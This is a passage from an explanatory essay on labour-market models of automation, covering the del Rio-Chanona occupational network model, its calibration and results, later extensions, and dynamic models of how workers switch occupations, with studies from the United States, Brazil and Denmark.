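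The substitution is simple for separations and openings. It is less obviously valid for hires, because the average of a curved function differs from the function evaluated at the average. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues expanded the hiring formula around its expected value and showed that the correction stays roughly constant as the labour force grows, while the number of hires grows in proportion. The relative error is therefore inversely proportional to the size of the labour force.

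The approximation closely matched ten simulations of 1.5 million workers, a hundredth of the American labour force. Results for small occupations are noisier. For example, the country has about 6,600 aircraft assemblers, so a simulation of that size includes only 66, and their unemployment rate fluctuates a lot. The article concludes that the approximation works for a labour force of at least 1.4 million, so in principle it could also describe a large region.

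Berryman (2025), whose thesis *An agent-based model of the labour market* extends the model, calls it more primitive than some newer simulations but considers the fast approximation its special advantage. The approximation lets researchers try thousands of parameter values in a reasonable time.

The approximation also gives long-term unemployment, which officially starts at 27 weeks, or exactly four steps. The number of people from occupation i who have been unemployed for k steps is the number who had been unemployed for k − 1 steps one step earlier, multiplied by the share of that occupation's unemployed who were not hired. This assumes that two people from the same occupation have the same chance of being hired, even if one has been looking for a year and the other lost her job last month.

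### Where the model settles

Suppose the target stops changing. Realised demand moves towards it in every step, but with the values above it stops slightly short. Random separations exceed random openings, so employers need a permanent small shortage of jobs to make them open enough extra vacancies. In the steady state,

dᵢ = dᵢ† − (δᵤ − δᵥ)eᵢ / (γ(1 − δᵥ))

which puts realised demand below the target by about 2.5% of employment.

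Employment and unemployment are harder to solve for. In a steady state, three numbers must be equal for every occupation: workers who lose their jobs in it, workers hired into it, and unemployed workers from it who find a job in any occupation. If too many people from an occupation are unemployed, they send more applications, and more of them usually get hired until the number finding work matches the number losing jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a steady state in every case they studied, but this doesn't prove that every network has one.

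The steady state depends on the network because each occupation's hires depend on how many people apply, which depends on unemployment and vacancies in all linked occupations. For example, unemployment among care workers may rise because clerks can easily become care workers. Changing the links or the target demand therefore changes where unemployment settles, even if the total number of jobs employers want stays the same.

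In general, a computer has to find the solution numerically rather than with a formula, because the unknowns for all 464 occupations appear in each other's equations, inside exponentials and fractions.

There is an exception if anyone can move anywhere equally easily (a "complete network"), all occupations are the same size, δᵤ and δᵥ both equal δ, and employers want exactly as many jobs as there are people. Vacancies then equal unemployment, and employers fill 1 − exp(−1), or 63%, of them in each step. Setting hires equal to separations gives

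unemployment rate = δ / (δ + 0.63)

This is the formula s / (s + f) from the two-state model, with a job-finding rate of 63% per step. With δ at 1.6%, unemployment would be 2.5%.

With the actual values of δᵤ and δᵥ, the complete network still reduces to two equations. Let E, U and V be total employment, unemployment and vacancies as shares of the labour force. Adding up realised demand gives V = U − 0.025E, and equating hires with separations gives V(1 − exp(−U/V)) = 0.016E. Solving these numerically gives an unemployment rate of 4.1%, the same as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report for the complete network. Reproducing this rate is a useful first check on a new program. Unemployment is higher on the observed network.

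### Where the parameter values come from

| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Random separations, δᵤ | 1.6% per step | Fit to the Beveridge curve |
| Random openings, δᵥ | 1.2% per step | Fit to the Beveridge curve |
| Length of a step | 6.75 weeks | Fit to the Beveridge curve |
| Speed of adjustment, γ | 0.16 per step | Assumed to be 10 × δᵤ |
| Self-loop, r | 0.55 | Yearly rate of occupational change |

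To choose the first three, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues imitated a business cycle. They made total target demand follow a sine wave, with every occupation rising and falling in proportion. Judging by eye that the American economy had completed about three-quarters of a cycle between December 2007 and December 2018, they set the length of a full cycle at 14.6 years. They then searched through combinations of δᵤ, δᵥ, the length of a step and the height of the wave. For each one they drew the simulated Beveridge curve and measured how much the area inside it overlapped with the area inside the real one. The best fit had demand swinging 6.5% above and below its average. (Anyone who programs this from the working paper should use sin(2πt/T) for the wave, where T is the length of the cycle, and maximise the overlap. The printed formulas have both wrong.)

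The fitted separation rate is equivalent to about 1% a month, far below the 3.5% that Shimer estimated. At that rate, workers in the model keep their jobs for eight years on average if employers make no extra dismissals.

No data were available for γ. The team tried half and twice the chosen value and found similar changes in unemployment, but much lower values produced unemployment rates above 15%.

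The calculation of r is less convincing. Earlier studies estimated that 19% of American workers change occupation in a year, so 81% do not. In the model, only unemployed people can change occupation. With an unemployment rate of 6% and 7.7 steps in a year, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues solved (0.94 + 0.06r)^7.7 = 0.81 and got 0.55. But this equation assumes that every unemployed person finds a job in every step. In the calibrated steady state fewer than a third do, and a year's hires add up to only about 12% of the labour force. Even if every hire changed occupation, the model would fall well short of 19%.

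In *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model*, Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to estimate δᵤ, δᵥ and r from the model's output. They ran the American version for 600 steps, or about 78 years, with an automation shock after 30. The method recovered the original values, so the output contains enough information to identify them. However, they had no suitable real labour-market data and used data generated by the model, so their results can't show whether 1.6%, 1.2% and 0.55 are right for the United States. In a smaller test with ten invented occupations, the version of the method that gave the most precise estimates was also overconfident.

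### Why the Beveridge curve loops

The Beveridge curve plots unemployment on the horizontal axis and vacancies on the vertical axis. In the United States, unemployment is usually higher as vacancies recover from a recession than it was at the same vacancy rate on the way down, so the curve loops anticlockwise. The simulated curve also loops anticlockwise, even though the network, the hiring rule and all the rates stay the same throughout, whereas the standard interpretation of the American loop is that employers and job seekers have become worse at finding each other.

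The delay in hiring explains this. When target demand starts to fall, employers open fewer vacancies. Unemployment rises more gradually, because people who lose their jobs at the usual rate take longer to find new ones, so the point on the diagram moves down and then right. When demand recovers, employers can open vacancies straight away, but unemployment falls only as they fill them, so the point moves up and then left.

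This happens only if δᵤ is larger than δᵥ. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues lowered δᵤ from 1.6% to 1.2% in small steps while raising δᵥ from 1.2% to 1.6%. The loop narrowed, flipped to clockwise and widened again. When the two rates were equal, the observed network still gave a clockwise loop, while the complete network gave a figure of eight.

The steady state suggests why the loop's direction depends on whether δᵤ or δᵥ is larger. When δᵤ is larger, employers are always opening extra vacancies to keep up with separations. They can stop doing this in a downturn, so vacancies move first. When δᵥ is larger, employers are always dismissing extra people to keep the number of jobs down. A downturn immediately increases those dismissals and a recovery reduces them, so unemployment moves first and the loop reverses.

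In the calibrated cycle, employers need almost no extra dismissals, because target demand never falls faster than about 2.8% of its average level a year (0.065 × 2π / 14.6) and ordinary turnover can reduce the number of jobs by about 2.9% a year. The simulated recession therefore consists almost entirely of reduced hiring, whereas real employers laid off many people in 2008 and 2009. As a result, fitting the Beveridge curve barely tests the dismissal rule, on which the automation scenarios depend much more.

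The parameter search selected for overlapping areas, not direction, so it is mildly encouraging that the loop goes the right way. The result shows that a business cycle alone can produce an anticlockwise loop. It doesn't rule out that matching also got worse after the financial crisis, and in the model a less connected network moves the whole curve outward.

### How automation enters

Automation enters the model only through the target demand, which the researcher supplies, so the same program can simulate other shocks. *Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil* (2025), for instance, extends the model to combinations of occupation and region and takes the target demand for each from a separate model of the economy.

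To model automation, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues start with a score between 0 and 1 for each occupation, from either Frey and Osborne or Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They treat it as the share of the occupation's working hours that will no longer be needed. They acknowledge that this is a convenience, because neither score was meant to measure that. They then divide the remaining hours equally among all workers, so that everyone works less and the total number of jobs stays the same.

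A hypothetical economy has three occupations with 100 workers each, all on a 40-hour week:

| Occupation | Score | Weekly hours before | Weekly hours after | Jobs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0.9 | 4,000 | 400 | 20 |
| Drivers | 0.5 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Nurses | 0.1 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 180 |

Only 6,000 hours of work remain for 300 people, so the working week falls to 20 hours. Dividing each occupation's hours by 20 gives its new target. In general,

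final target = initial target × (1 − score) / (1 − average score)

where the average is weighted by employment. An occupation grows if its score is below average and shrinks if it is above. The drivers lose half their work and none of their jobs. If every occupation had the same score, no target would change, however high the score was.

The assumption of shorter hours has some support, since working hours have fallen substantially over the long run while unemployment has shown no trend. But the model leaves out cheaper output and new tasks, the usual reasons for an occupation to grow. Nurses gain jobs in the model because each nurse works less. The advantage of holding total demand constant is that the economy as a whole has no shortage of jobs, so any increase in unemployment during the transition must come from moving people between occupations.

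Before the shock, the model runs until it reaches a steady state based on employment in 2016. Each target then follows an S-shaped curve from its initial to its final level over 30 years:

target at time t = initial + (final − initial) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the midpoint, 15 years after the start, and k is 0.79 if t is in years. (The working paper omits the minus sign before k, which would make the target move in the wrong direction.) Studies of how technologies spread often find this shape, with a few early adopters, then a rush, then stragglers.

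Although the shock lasts 30 years, about 96% of the change happens in the middle ten, and it takes only 5.6 years to go from 10% to 90% complete. At the midpoint, a target moves by a fifth of its total change in one year.

Ordinary turnover can't keep up with the decline in the occupations that shrink most. It can absorb a total decline of up to about 14%, but the clerks in the example lose 80% of their jobs. At the steepest point, the target number of clerk jobs falls by 16 a year out of the original 100. Turnover can remove only about two of those 16, so employers have to dismiss people for most of the rest.

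## What the network model predicts and how far to trust it

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues first ran the model with Frey and Osborne's scores as the shock. Unemployment rose from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7%, then fell. On a complete network, where anyone can take any job, the same shock raised unemployment only from 4.1% to 4.7%. In a labour force of 150 million, these increases amount to about 2.1 million and 900,000 more unemployed people, respectively.

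Total demand for workers stays constant, so the 1.4-point increase comes from the time people need to reach the new jobs. Of this, 0.6 points arise even on the complete network, where workers can move between any two occupations, because some dismissed workers don't find work straight away. The other 0.8 points come from limits on which occupations workers can move to.

Those limits matter even more for long-term unemployment, which rose from about 2.1% to 2.6% of the labour force on the observed network but stayed close to 1.0% on the complete one. The article concludes that automation raises long-term unemployment even more than overall unemployment. Its figures don't really support this, since both rise by about 27% at the peak.

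### Why unemployment settles lower

After the shock, unemployment on the observed network settled at 5.10%, slightly below the initial 5.28%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues think this happens because linked occupations tend to have similar risk scores. Jobs disappear from some parts of the network and multiply in others, so most people end up in low-risk occupations that have many links to each other. An unemployed person there can reach more vacancies, and fewer vacancies stay open for lack of applicants. During the transition, the same clustering hurts people who lose their jobs in a shrinking part of the network, because the neighbouring occupations are shrinking too.

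To test this explanation, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues randomly shuffled the scores among the 464 occupations, which removed the clustering but kept the same mix of high and low scores. In five such shuffles, unemployment never settled below its initial level. When they then assigned the scores so that similar occupations had similar risks, unemployment again settled lower. These results are good evidence for the explanation within the model, but only weak evidence that automation would reduce unemployment in the long run, because the fall is under 0.2 percentage points and depends on which occupations shrink.

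### Equal risk, unequal outcomes

Occupations with the same risk score see the same percentage change in unemployment on the complete network, but often not on the observed network. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both score about 0.72, but long-term unemployment, averaged over the 30 years of the shock, rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by 17% among pharmacy aides. Pharmacy aides can move fairly easily into growing occupations.

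Automation in other occupations can also hurt workers whose own jobs are at low risk. Childcare workers and electricians have risk scores below 0.2, and employers want more of both, yet their long-term unemployment rises. Electricians' unemployment first falls as new vacancies open, then rises when displaced workers from nearby occupations start applying for those jobs.

The working paper lists results for every occupation, which differ slightly from the published ones:

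| Occupation | Risk score | Unemployment before the shock | Change in unemployment | Change in long-term unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofers | 0.90 | 3.6% | +57% | +154% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.90 | 8.0% | +16% | +11% |
| Childcare workers | 0.08 | 5.0% | +3% | +7% |
| Compliance officers | 0.08 | 3.4% | −10% | −30% |

The changes are percentages of the initial unemployment rate, so some look larger than they are. Unemployment rises by 57% among roofers and 16% among secretaries, but the difference is much smaller in percentage points, about 2.1 against 1.3. Among childcare workers it rises only slightly, from 5.0% to just under 5.2%, but a risk score alone would have predicted a fall.

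### Low pay and missing links

For each occupation, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the change in unemployment on the observed network with the change on the complete one. Low-wage occupations were more likely to do worse on the observed network, while almost all high-wage occupations did better. This is probably because barriers between occupations protect some workers from competition and limit where others can move. A displaced cashier can compete for a surgeon's job on the complete network, but on the observed network she competes with other low-paid workers instead.

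This pattern depends on the risk scores. Frey and Osborne rated low-paid work as the most automatable, so low-wage occupations shrink together in this scenario. With the machine-learning scores from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the network effects were not significantly correlated with wages. The newer language-model scores are higher for well-paid occupations, so a shock based on them might crowd a different group of workers together.

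Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also simulated retraining by adding links to the network that let workers move between occupations. Each link joined two occupations that share work activities, one where long-term unemployment rose substantially and one where it fell. The extra links reduced the harm from automation. But the model treats retraining as free and immediately effective for everyone in the occupation, so the experiment shows what retraining could achieve if it always succeeded.

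The model may be more useful for deciding whom to retrain. Machinists and avionics technicians (who maintain aircraft electronics) have the same suitability score for machine learning, 0.70. In the working paper's simulation, long-term unemployment rises slightly among machinists but falls by more than 20% among avionics technicians, so retraining would help machinists more.

### When a technology affects every occupation

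In the model, the machine-learning scores caused no noticeable change in total unemployment, because most occupations have similar scores and only differences from the average move jobs.

Suppose the average machine-learning score is 0.7. An occupation scoring 0.74 keeps 26% of its working hours, compared with an average of 30%, so it loses 13% of its jobs. An occupation scoring 0.66 gains 13%. Ordinary turnover can absorb a 13% decline over the shock, so employers hardly need to dismiss anyone. Frey and Osborne's scores are much more spread out. If their average were 0.6, an occupation scoring 0.9 would lose three-quarters of its jobs.

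Broad technologies may still harm workers, even though unemployment stays low in the model. In the example with an average of 0.7, machines take over 70% of all working hours, and a 40-hour week shrinks to 12 hours. Unemployment stays low only because employers in the model share the remaining work equally among everyone. Real employers might prefer to keep 30% of their staff on full hours. The model also has no wages, so it can't show whether anyone could live on 12 hours' pay.

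The result means that a broad technology needs less reallocation between occupations than a narrow one, as long as total demand for workers doesn't fall. If it does fall, similar scores become a disadvantage, because displaced workers have few growing occupations to move into.

### How much the assumptions matter

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested the assumption about total demand by letting it rise or fall by 5% in the Frey and Osborne scenario. When demand fell, unemployment got worse in every occupation, and low-risk occupations were no longer largely spared. They also spread the shock over 20 or 40 years instead of 30, and found that unemployment rose more when automation was faster.

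Overfitting is another concern, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose several parameters to reproduce a single American business cycle. In the published version, they therefore also tried setting the rates of random separations and openings without the Beveridge curve. The exact unemployment figures changed, but the overall results for occupations and the economy were similar.

The choice of risk scores affects the results more than any of these checks. Replacing Frey and Osborne's scores with the machine-learning ones reduces the rise from 1.4 points to almost zero. The simulation also treats both sets of scores as shares of work lost, which neither was meant to measure, so the peak of 6.7% is hypothetical and has little value as a forecast. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues say that accurate predictions would require better calibration and a model that accounts for wages.

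The assumption that the network is fixed is harder to test. The network is built from past moves, which depended on the wages and vacancies of the time, and Berryman suggests using a measure of what workers are capable of doing instead. Lee, Jeong and Lee (2024), in *Automation Will Set Occupational Mobility Free*, argue that automation will change the structure of the network and make it easier to change occupations. If they are right, the model overstates how long people stay stuck. Fair and Guerrero (2023), in *Endogenous Labour Flow Networks*, avoid relying on past moves by using a model that generates the pattern of moves itself.

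The survey behind the network also has flaws. Interviewers sometimes record the same job under two occupations, which creates false moves and makes it look easier to change occupation than it is. The survey loses people who move house. Berryman estimates that this removes only 1.5% of occupational moves, but the calculation seems to be wrong. About 10% of people move house in a year and 15% of those also change occupation, so 1.5% is the share of all people who do both. In a related survey for 2019, about 11% of respondents had changed occupation, so the network could be missing roughly one move in seven.

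### Adding wages and on-the-job search

Berryman reran the Frey and Osborne shock with three changes to the way people look for work. In one version, workers preferred occupations with higher median pay. Total unemployment barely changed, but low-paid occupations with few links into them tended to do worse. Low-paid occupations with many links were able to make up for their low pay.

In this version, pay affects where people apply but never changes, so the assumption of fixed wages remains untested. If employers raised pay wherever vacancies stayed open, more people would apply there and the transition might be shorter, but higher pay would do little for a clerk whose occupation has no link to the one with the vacancy.

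In another version of the model, some employees look for a new job while they still have one, and unemployment is higher when more of them do so. Berryman suggests this is because unemployed people face more competition for each vacancy. That is plausible, but the equations imply a second cause. When a worker moves directly from one job to another, her old job disappears instead of becoming a vacancy, and the employer restores it only gradually. If 0.5% of employees changed jobs in each step, this alone would keep the total number of jobs about 3% lower. Real employers usually advertise for a replacement much sooner, so the model probably exaggerates the harm from on-the-job search.

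The third change lets people send several applications at once. When unemployed people competed with employees, sending two applications per step instead of one reduced unemployment a lot, and each further application helped less. But on the complete network, with no employees applying, unemployment rose slightly when each unemployed person sent 15 applications per step. Benefit rules that require people to apply for ever more jobs could therefore be counterproductive. Berryman did not fit the new parameters to data, so these results indicate only the direction of the effects and not their size.

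### Brazil

Berryman also used the model to study economic development in Brazil between 2018 and 2030, with a network that includes moves between regions as well as occupations. Productivity grows by an extra 0.5% a year in manufacturing in one scenario and in agriculture in the other. Average unemployment was almost the same in both scenarios and the baseline, at 6.27% to 6.29%.

The total effect is small, but the effects on different workers vary more. In the manufacturing scenario, demand for textile workers and demand for clothing machinists in São Paulo change by similar amounts. Textile workers are almost unaffected because they can find other jobs, but unemployment rises among clothing machinists because the occupations they could most easily move into are also shrinking. When agriculture becomes more productive, unemployment rises sharply among agricultural workers, the lowest-paid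 group, while managers, professionals and technicians do better than in the baseline.

Differences between occupations explained 43% to 46% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between regions only 3% to 4%. Each scenario raised productivity equally in every region, so the small regional share doesn't show that geography is unimportant. Berryman had no Brazilian vacancy data and used the American parameters instead. Berryman says that a later article supersedes these figures.

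In both countries, workers with the same direct loss of demand fare differently depending on which other jobs they can reach. This is the model's most believable result, and it doesn't depend much on the exact parameters. But none of these studies compares the predictions for particular occupations with what later happened to the people in them. The high correlation between simulated and observed moves is weak evidence, since the observed moves were used to build the network. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest fitting the model to changes in occupational employment during past recessions. Leaving one recession out of the fitting would allow a real test of the model's predictions.

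### AI systems as job applicants

In the network model, employers always want enough people to employ the whole labour force, so the model cannot represent a technology that keeps taking jobs as they appear. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates that possibility. In its simulation, AI systems apply for jobs alongside people, and a firm hires the cheapest applicant who is good enough. Hiring an AI worker and buying software are equivalent here, since in both cases a machine fills the position at a certain cost per period.

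The simulation has 300 people and 25 firms, and each firm starts with eight positions. Firms add positions when they expect an extra one to pay for itself. They dismiss a person if an AI system could do the job and the savings over 12 periods would exceed the cost of firing. People need time to find vacancies, while AI systems see every vacancy at once and can apply to several.

In the main case, where AI costs 70% as much as a person, its arrival raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points, so about 12 fewer people have jobs. Firms dismiss about 22 people, most of whom find work again. To separate the effect of layoffs from that of reduced hiring, Fofanah raised the cost of firing until firms dismissed nobody. Employment still fell by five, because AI systems took vacancies that people would otherwise have filled. Dismissals therefore account for the other seven lost jobs.

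The result depends mostly on how much more firms can sell when they cut their prices:

| Elasticity of demand | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | Fall in the number of people employed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 21.6 |
| 2 (main case) | 4.1 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

AI ends up with about a third of the jobs in every row of the table. When demand is elastic, firms create enough new positions for people to keep their jobs. When Fofanah prevented firms from adding or removing positions, unemployment rose by 23.7 percentage points, so most of the potential displacement disappears once firms can expand.

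Unemployment rises more when AI is more expensive. If AI costs as much as a worker, unemployment rises by 9.2 points instead of 4.1, even though firms dismiss nobody. AI systems still fill many of the vacancies, and firms save nothing that would let them expand. This resembles Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so" automation.

Fofanah describes the parameters as stylized and says the results are not estimates for real markets. The starting point is especially unrealistic. Unemployment is about 32% after AI arrives in the main case, so it must have been about 28% before, and when jobs are that scarce, extra competition for vacancies is bound to hurt workers. The simulation also fixes wages, and it has no separate occupations, so it leaves out the mismatch that drives unemployment in the network model. A real economy could have both the mismatch and the extra competition.

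The elasticities may also be too favourable to workers. A single firm that cuts its prices can attract its rivals' customers, so its sales may rise a lot. If all firms adopt AI and cut their prices together, total sales grow only as much as buyers want more of the product. In the simulation, every firm can expand without taking sales from the others. Losses were largest at the lowest elasticity Fofanah tried, 1.5, which is still well above the 0.5 in the earlier payslip example.

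## Transition paths when workers plan ahead

Workers in the network model move to where there are vacancies, without considering pay or planning ahead. Many economists instead assume that workers estimate what each occupation would be worth over the rest of their careers and switch if the gain exceeds the cost. In each period, wages adjust until the number of workers employers want in each occupation equals the number willing to work in it. Researchers developed most of these models to study foreign trade, so the early results concern moves between industries, but the method also works for occupations.

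### What an occupation is worth

The version in Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2018), *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, rests on two equations. Let Vᵢ(t) be the expected lifetime value, in year t, of working in occupation i. A worker earns this year's wage there and then chooses where to work next year:

Vᵢ(t) = log wᵢ(t) + ν log Σₖ exp([βVₖ(t+1) − τᵢₖ] / ν)

- wᵢ(t) is the real wage. Taking its logarithm means that a 10% raise is worth the same to a clerk as to a surgeon.
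- β is the weight that workers give to next year compared with this year.
- τᵢₖ is the cost of switching from occupation i to occupation k, measured in well-being rather than money. Staying costs nothing.
- ν measures how much personal circumstances vary. Chaudhuri and McLaren (2007), in *Some Simple Analytics of Trade and Labor Mobility*, give the examples of a worker who is bored with her job and one who stays put because a child is in the last year of school. If ν is large, such reasons dominate and pay has little influence.

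The second term is the average value of the best available choice, before workers know their circumstances that year. The share of workers in i who choose k is

μᵢₖ(t) = exp([βVₖ(t+1) − τᵢₖ] / ν) / Σₕ exp([βVₕ(t+1) − τᵢₕ] / ν)

These shares determine next year's employment, which determines wages. But workers need to know future wages to make their choices, so a computer has to search for a path of wages that comes true when everyone expects it.

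### Clerks and technicians

Suppose there are 500 clerks and 500 technicians on equal pay, with β = 0.96, ν = 2 and τ = 6 in both directions. Each year 1/(1 + exp(6/2)), or 4.7%, of each group switches to the other occupation. About 24 people move each way, so employment in each occupation doesn't change.

Automation now unexpectedly and permanently cuts clerks' pay by 20%. If wages then stay fixed, solving the value equation shows that the value of a technician's job is 1.61 higher than that of a clerk's. The share of clerks who leave each year rises to 1/(1 + exp((6 − 0.96 × 1.61)/2)), or 9.7%, and the share of technicians who become clerks each year falls to 2.3%.

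The chance to leave later, which economists call option value, reduces clerks' lifetime loss from the equivalent of a permanent 20% pay cut to about 11%. Technicians' pay hasn't changed, but they also lose the equivalent of a permanent pay cut of about 5%, because clerical work has become a worse fallback.

In the full model wages don't stay fixed. As clerks leave, they become scarcer and their pay recovers. Suppose that clerks' pay relative to technicians' rises by 1% whenever their relative number falls by 1%. An approximate solution then gives these results:

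| Response of moves to pay (1/ν) | Time for half the adjustment | Clerks in the long run | Clerks' pay compared with technicians' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 years | 451 | 3% lower |
| 0.07 | 4.7 years | 472 | 11% lower |

The second row raises τ along with ν so that 4.7% of workers still switch when pay is equal. The value of 0.07 comes from Fan (2025), *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, which estimates it for moves between 15 groups of American occupations. It is low partly because grouping similar occupations leaves out the moves between them, which are the easiest. Pay stays unequal in both rows. Chaudhuri and McLaren show that such gaps can last forever even though some workers are always switching, because workers also switch for reasons other than pay.

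Workers who plan ahead also react to news. If the clerks in the fixed-wage example hear about the pay cut five years in advance, the share leaving rises immediately from 4.7% to 7.1%, and about 115 of the 500 clerks' jobs are empty by the time the cut arrives. With flexible wages, these early departures would raise clerks' pay until the shock came, when it would fall. Chaudhuri and McLaren warn that wages can reverse direction in this way, so rising pay in an occupation doesn't prove that its workers expect a good future.

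### How large are switching costs?

Surveys don't record switching costs, so researchers infer them from behaviour. If few workers move to better-paid industries, the cost must be high or pay must matter little to them. Workers' later moves help show what they expected. Artuç, Chaudhuri and McLaren (2007), in *Trade Shocks and Labor Adjustment*, applied this idea to American household surveys and found that both the average cost and its variation between workers were high. Riker and Swanson (2016) report in *A Survey of Empirical Models of Labor Transitions Following Trade Liberalization* that the average cost of changing industry was more than six years' wages.

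Hardly anyone who moves bears a cost that high, because people tend to move when their own circumstances make it unusually easy or attractive. Most of the others stay. As a result, when Artuç and colleagues simulated removing a tariff, workers in the industry that lost protection gained on average, even though wages there fell in both the short and the long run. Many of them would later move to industries where pay had risen. I would be cautious about extending this to automation, because the model has no unemployment and a worker close to retirement has little time to move.

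Later estimates are much lower. Riker and Swanson report costs of 1.4 to 2.7 years' wages in Brazil and 1.2 to 2.4 in Denmark, and a simpler method gives 2.2 for the United States. The Brazilian study, by Dix-Carneiro, attributes much of its difference from the original estimate to experience that workers lose when they change industry, which fits Traiberman's finding for Danish occupations. The estimated cost seems to include the effects of whatever else a model leaves out. Predicted adjustment times also vary, from two years for the United States under the simpler method to about nine years for Brazil. In the Danish study, only half of the long-run adjustment happens within seven years.

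### Solving the model without knowing every cost

Caliendo and colleagues studied how Chinese imports affected 22 industries in 50 American states. That makes 1,100 labour markets and over a million possible switching costs, far too many to estimate one by one. They avoided having to estimate these costs by solving for changes instead of levels.

Dividing this year's switching share by last year's cancels the constant cost τ, which last year's share already reflects. This year's share is therefore last year's multiplied by a growth factor, which depends on how the value of each destination has changed, and then rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%. In the fixed-wage example, 4.7% of clerks became technicians before the shock and 95.3% stayed. The relative attraction of technical work then rises by a factor of exp(0.96 × 1.61/2), or 2.16. Multiplying 4.7% by 2.16 gives 10.2%, and dividing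 that by the new total of 105.5% gives 9.7%, as before.

The same trick works for productivity and trade costs. Caliendo and colleagues call it "dynamic hat algebra", after the hat that economists write over a variable to mark a change. To estimate what would have happened without the growth in Chinese productivity, they computed how that alternative path would have differed from the one the economy actually followed. They still needed β, ν, some trade parameters and detailed data on who moved where, but they did not have to assume that the economy started in a steady state.

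The method predicts later moves by scaling those in the original data, so a move that nobody made in that data can never happen later. A missing link in the occupational network has the same effect. The method also assumes that switching costs stay constant, so anyone who thinks AI will make retraining easier has to specify by how much.

Caliendo and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition eliminated about 550,000 American manufacturing jobs, 16% of the decline between 2000 and 2007. Americans' welfare rose by 0.2% on average, but the effect ranged from a loss of 0.8% to a gain of 1% depending on where people worked. In the model, people without jobs have chosen not to work, so it can't measure involuntary unemployment.

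Fan applies the method to automation but makes occupations with similar skills closer substitutes. In the basic model, a fall in clerks' pay increases moves to all other occupations by the same proportion. With Fan's change, workers lose their best alternatives when a technology hits similar occupations together. With gradual automation, employment shifts absorbed about two-thirds of the change in demand, and switching occupations recovered about half of workers' lost wages. In a scenario where AI reaches the same scale by 2030, employment shifts at first absorb less than a third of the change, and switching recovers about a third of the lost wages.

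### Robots in Denmark

In the model in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum 2021), both workers and firms plan ahead. Denmark imports nearly all its industrial robots, so Humlum used customs records to identify the firms that bought them, then linked those firms to records of their workers from 1995 to 2015. He compared 454 adopters with firms in the same industry that had similar sales and spent a similar share of their wages on production-line workers. Four years after adoption, adopters' sales were about 20% higher than those of the comparison firms. Their total wages for production workers, such as welders and assemblers, were about 20% lower, while those for engineers, researchers and skilled technicians were about 30% higher.

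Despite these gains, only 31% of Danish manufacturers had robots by 2018, almost 30 years after the technology arrived. In the model, a firm adopts robots when the extra profit it expects exceeds a one-off cost. Large firms gain the most, so they adopt first, and others follow as the cost falls. This produces the S-shaped adoption curve that the network model assumes. Humlum infers the cost from how long firms waited. For firms that adopted in 2015, it averaged about 25% of a year's sales, roughly twice the likely cost of buying and installing the robots. Reorganizing production probably accounts for some of the difference.

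His workers choose between three occupations in manufacturing and services, gain experience and retire at 65. Comparing the economy with one in which robots never arrived gives these effects on real wages by 2019:

| Workers | Effect of robots |
|---|---|
| Production workers in manufacturing | −5.4% |
| Engineers, researchers and technicians in manufacturing | +3.3% |
| Other groups | +0.4% to +1.3% |
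| Average | +0.8% |

The workers who lose make up only about 3% of Danish employment. The older ones lose most, because changing occupation is harder for them and they have fewer years left to benefit from it. Younger production workers suffer the same fall in pay but can expect to move into occupations where pay is rising.

If nobody could switch, manufacturing production workers' wages would have fallen by about 40%, roughly eight times as much as with switching. This number is less certain than it looks because it depends on how strongly workers respond to pay. Humlum's own estimate implied a much weaker response than earlier studies had found, but he used a typical value from those studies. With his own estimate, fewer workers would have left and the wage loss with switching would have been larger. The model also has no unemployment, whereas Bessen and colleagues found that Dutch workers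 at automating firms lost income mainly through time without work.

### Incumbents and newcomers

Retirement and the entry of new workers change the workforce even if nobody switches occupation. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, ask when most of the adjustment comes from people already working and when it depends on a new generation. They compare the United States from 1900 to 1940, when electricity and assembly lines transformed manufacturing, with 1980 to 2019, when information technology spread. An occupation counts as more exposed if more of its workers were in industries that used the new technology heavily. Exposure here means rising demand, unlike in the automation scores.

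In the early period, employment in exposed occupations such as machinists and toolmakers grew quickly, within 20 years. Men over 30 moved into them almost as readily as younger men, whose response was only 21% larger. After 1980, the exposed occupations included scientists, instructors and managers. Their relative pay rose within a decade, but their relative employment did not clearly grow until after 2000. Men under 30 accounted for nearly all of that growth. After 40 years, the employment response was only about half to two-thirds as large as in the earlier period.

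The order in which pay and employment rose helps to distinguish slow adoption by firms from slow adjustment by workers, which employment figures alone can't do. If firms had been slow to adopt computers, pay and employment would have risen slowly together. Pay rose decades before employment, which suggests that employers wanted workers they couldn't find.

Adão and colleagues attribute the contrast to skill specificity, meaning how much the skills a new technology requires differ from those that other workers already have. Occupations exposed to information technology had an unusual mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks, unlike those exposed to the earlier manufacturing innovations. Among occupations exposed to information technology, employment growth was weaker and pay growth was stronger in those with a more unusual mix, though the estimates are imprecise.

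This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two episodes. There are no good task data for 1900, so the study applies later task ratings to the earlier occupations. The census didn't record income before 1940, so the early evidence on pay comes from manufacturing as a whole. More reassuringly, younger workers also led the growth of computer-intensive occupations in all 17 developed countries for which the study had data.

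The model behind the argument reduces to a short equation for each generation g:

x_g(t) = ηω(t) + ψq_g

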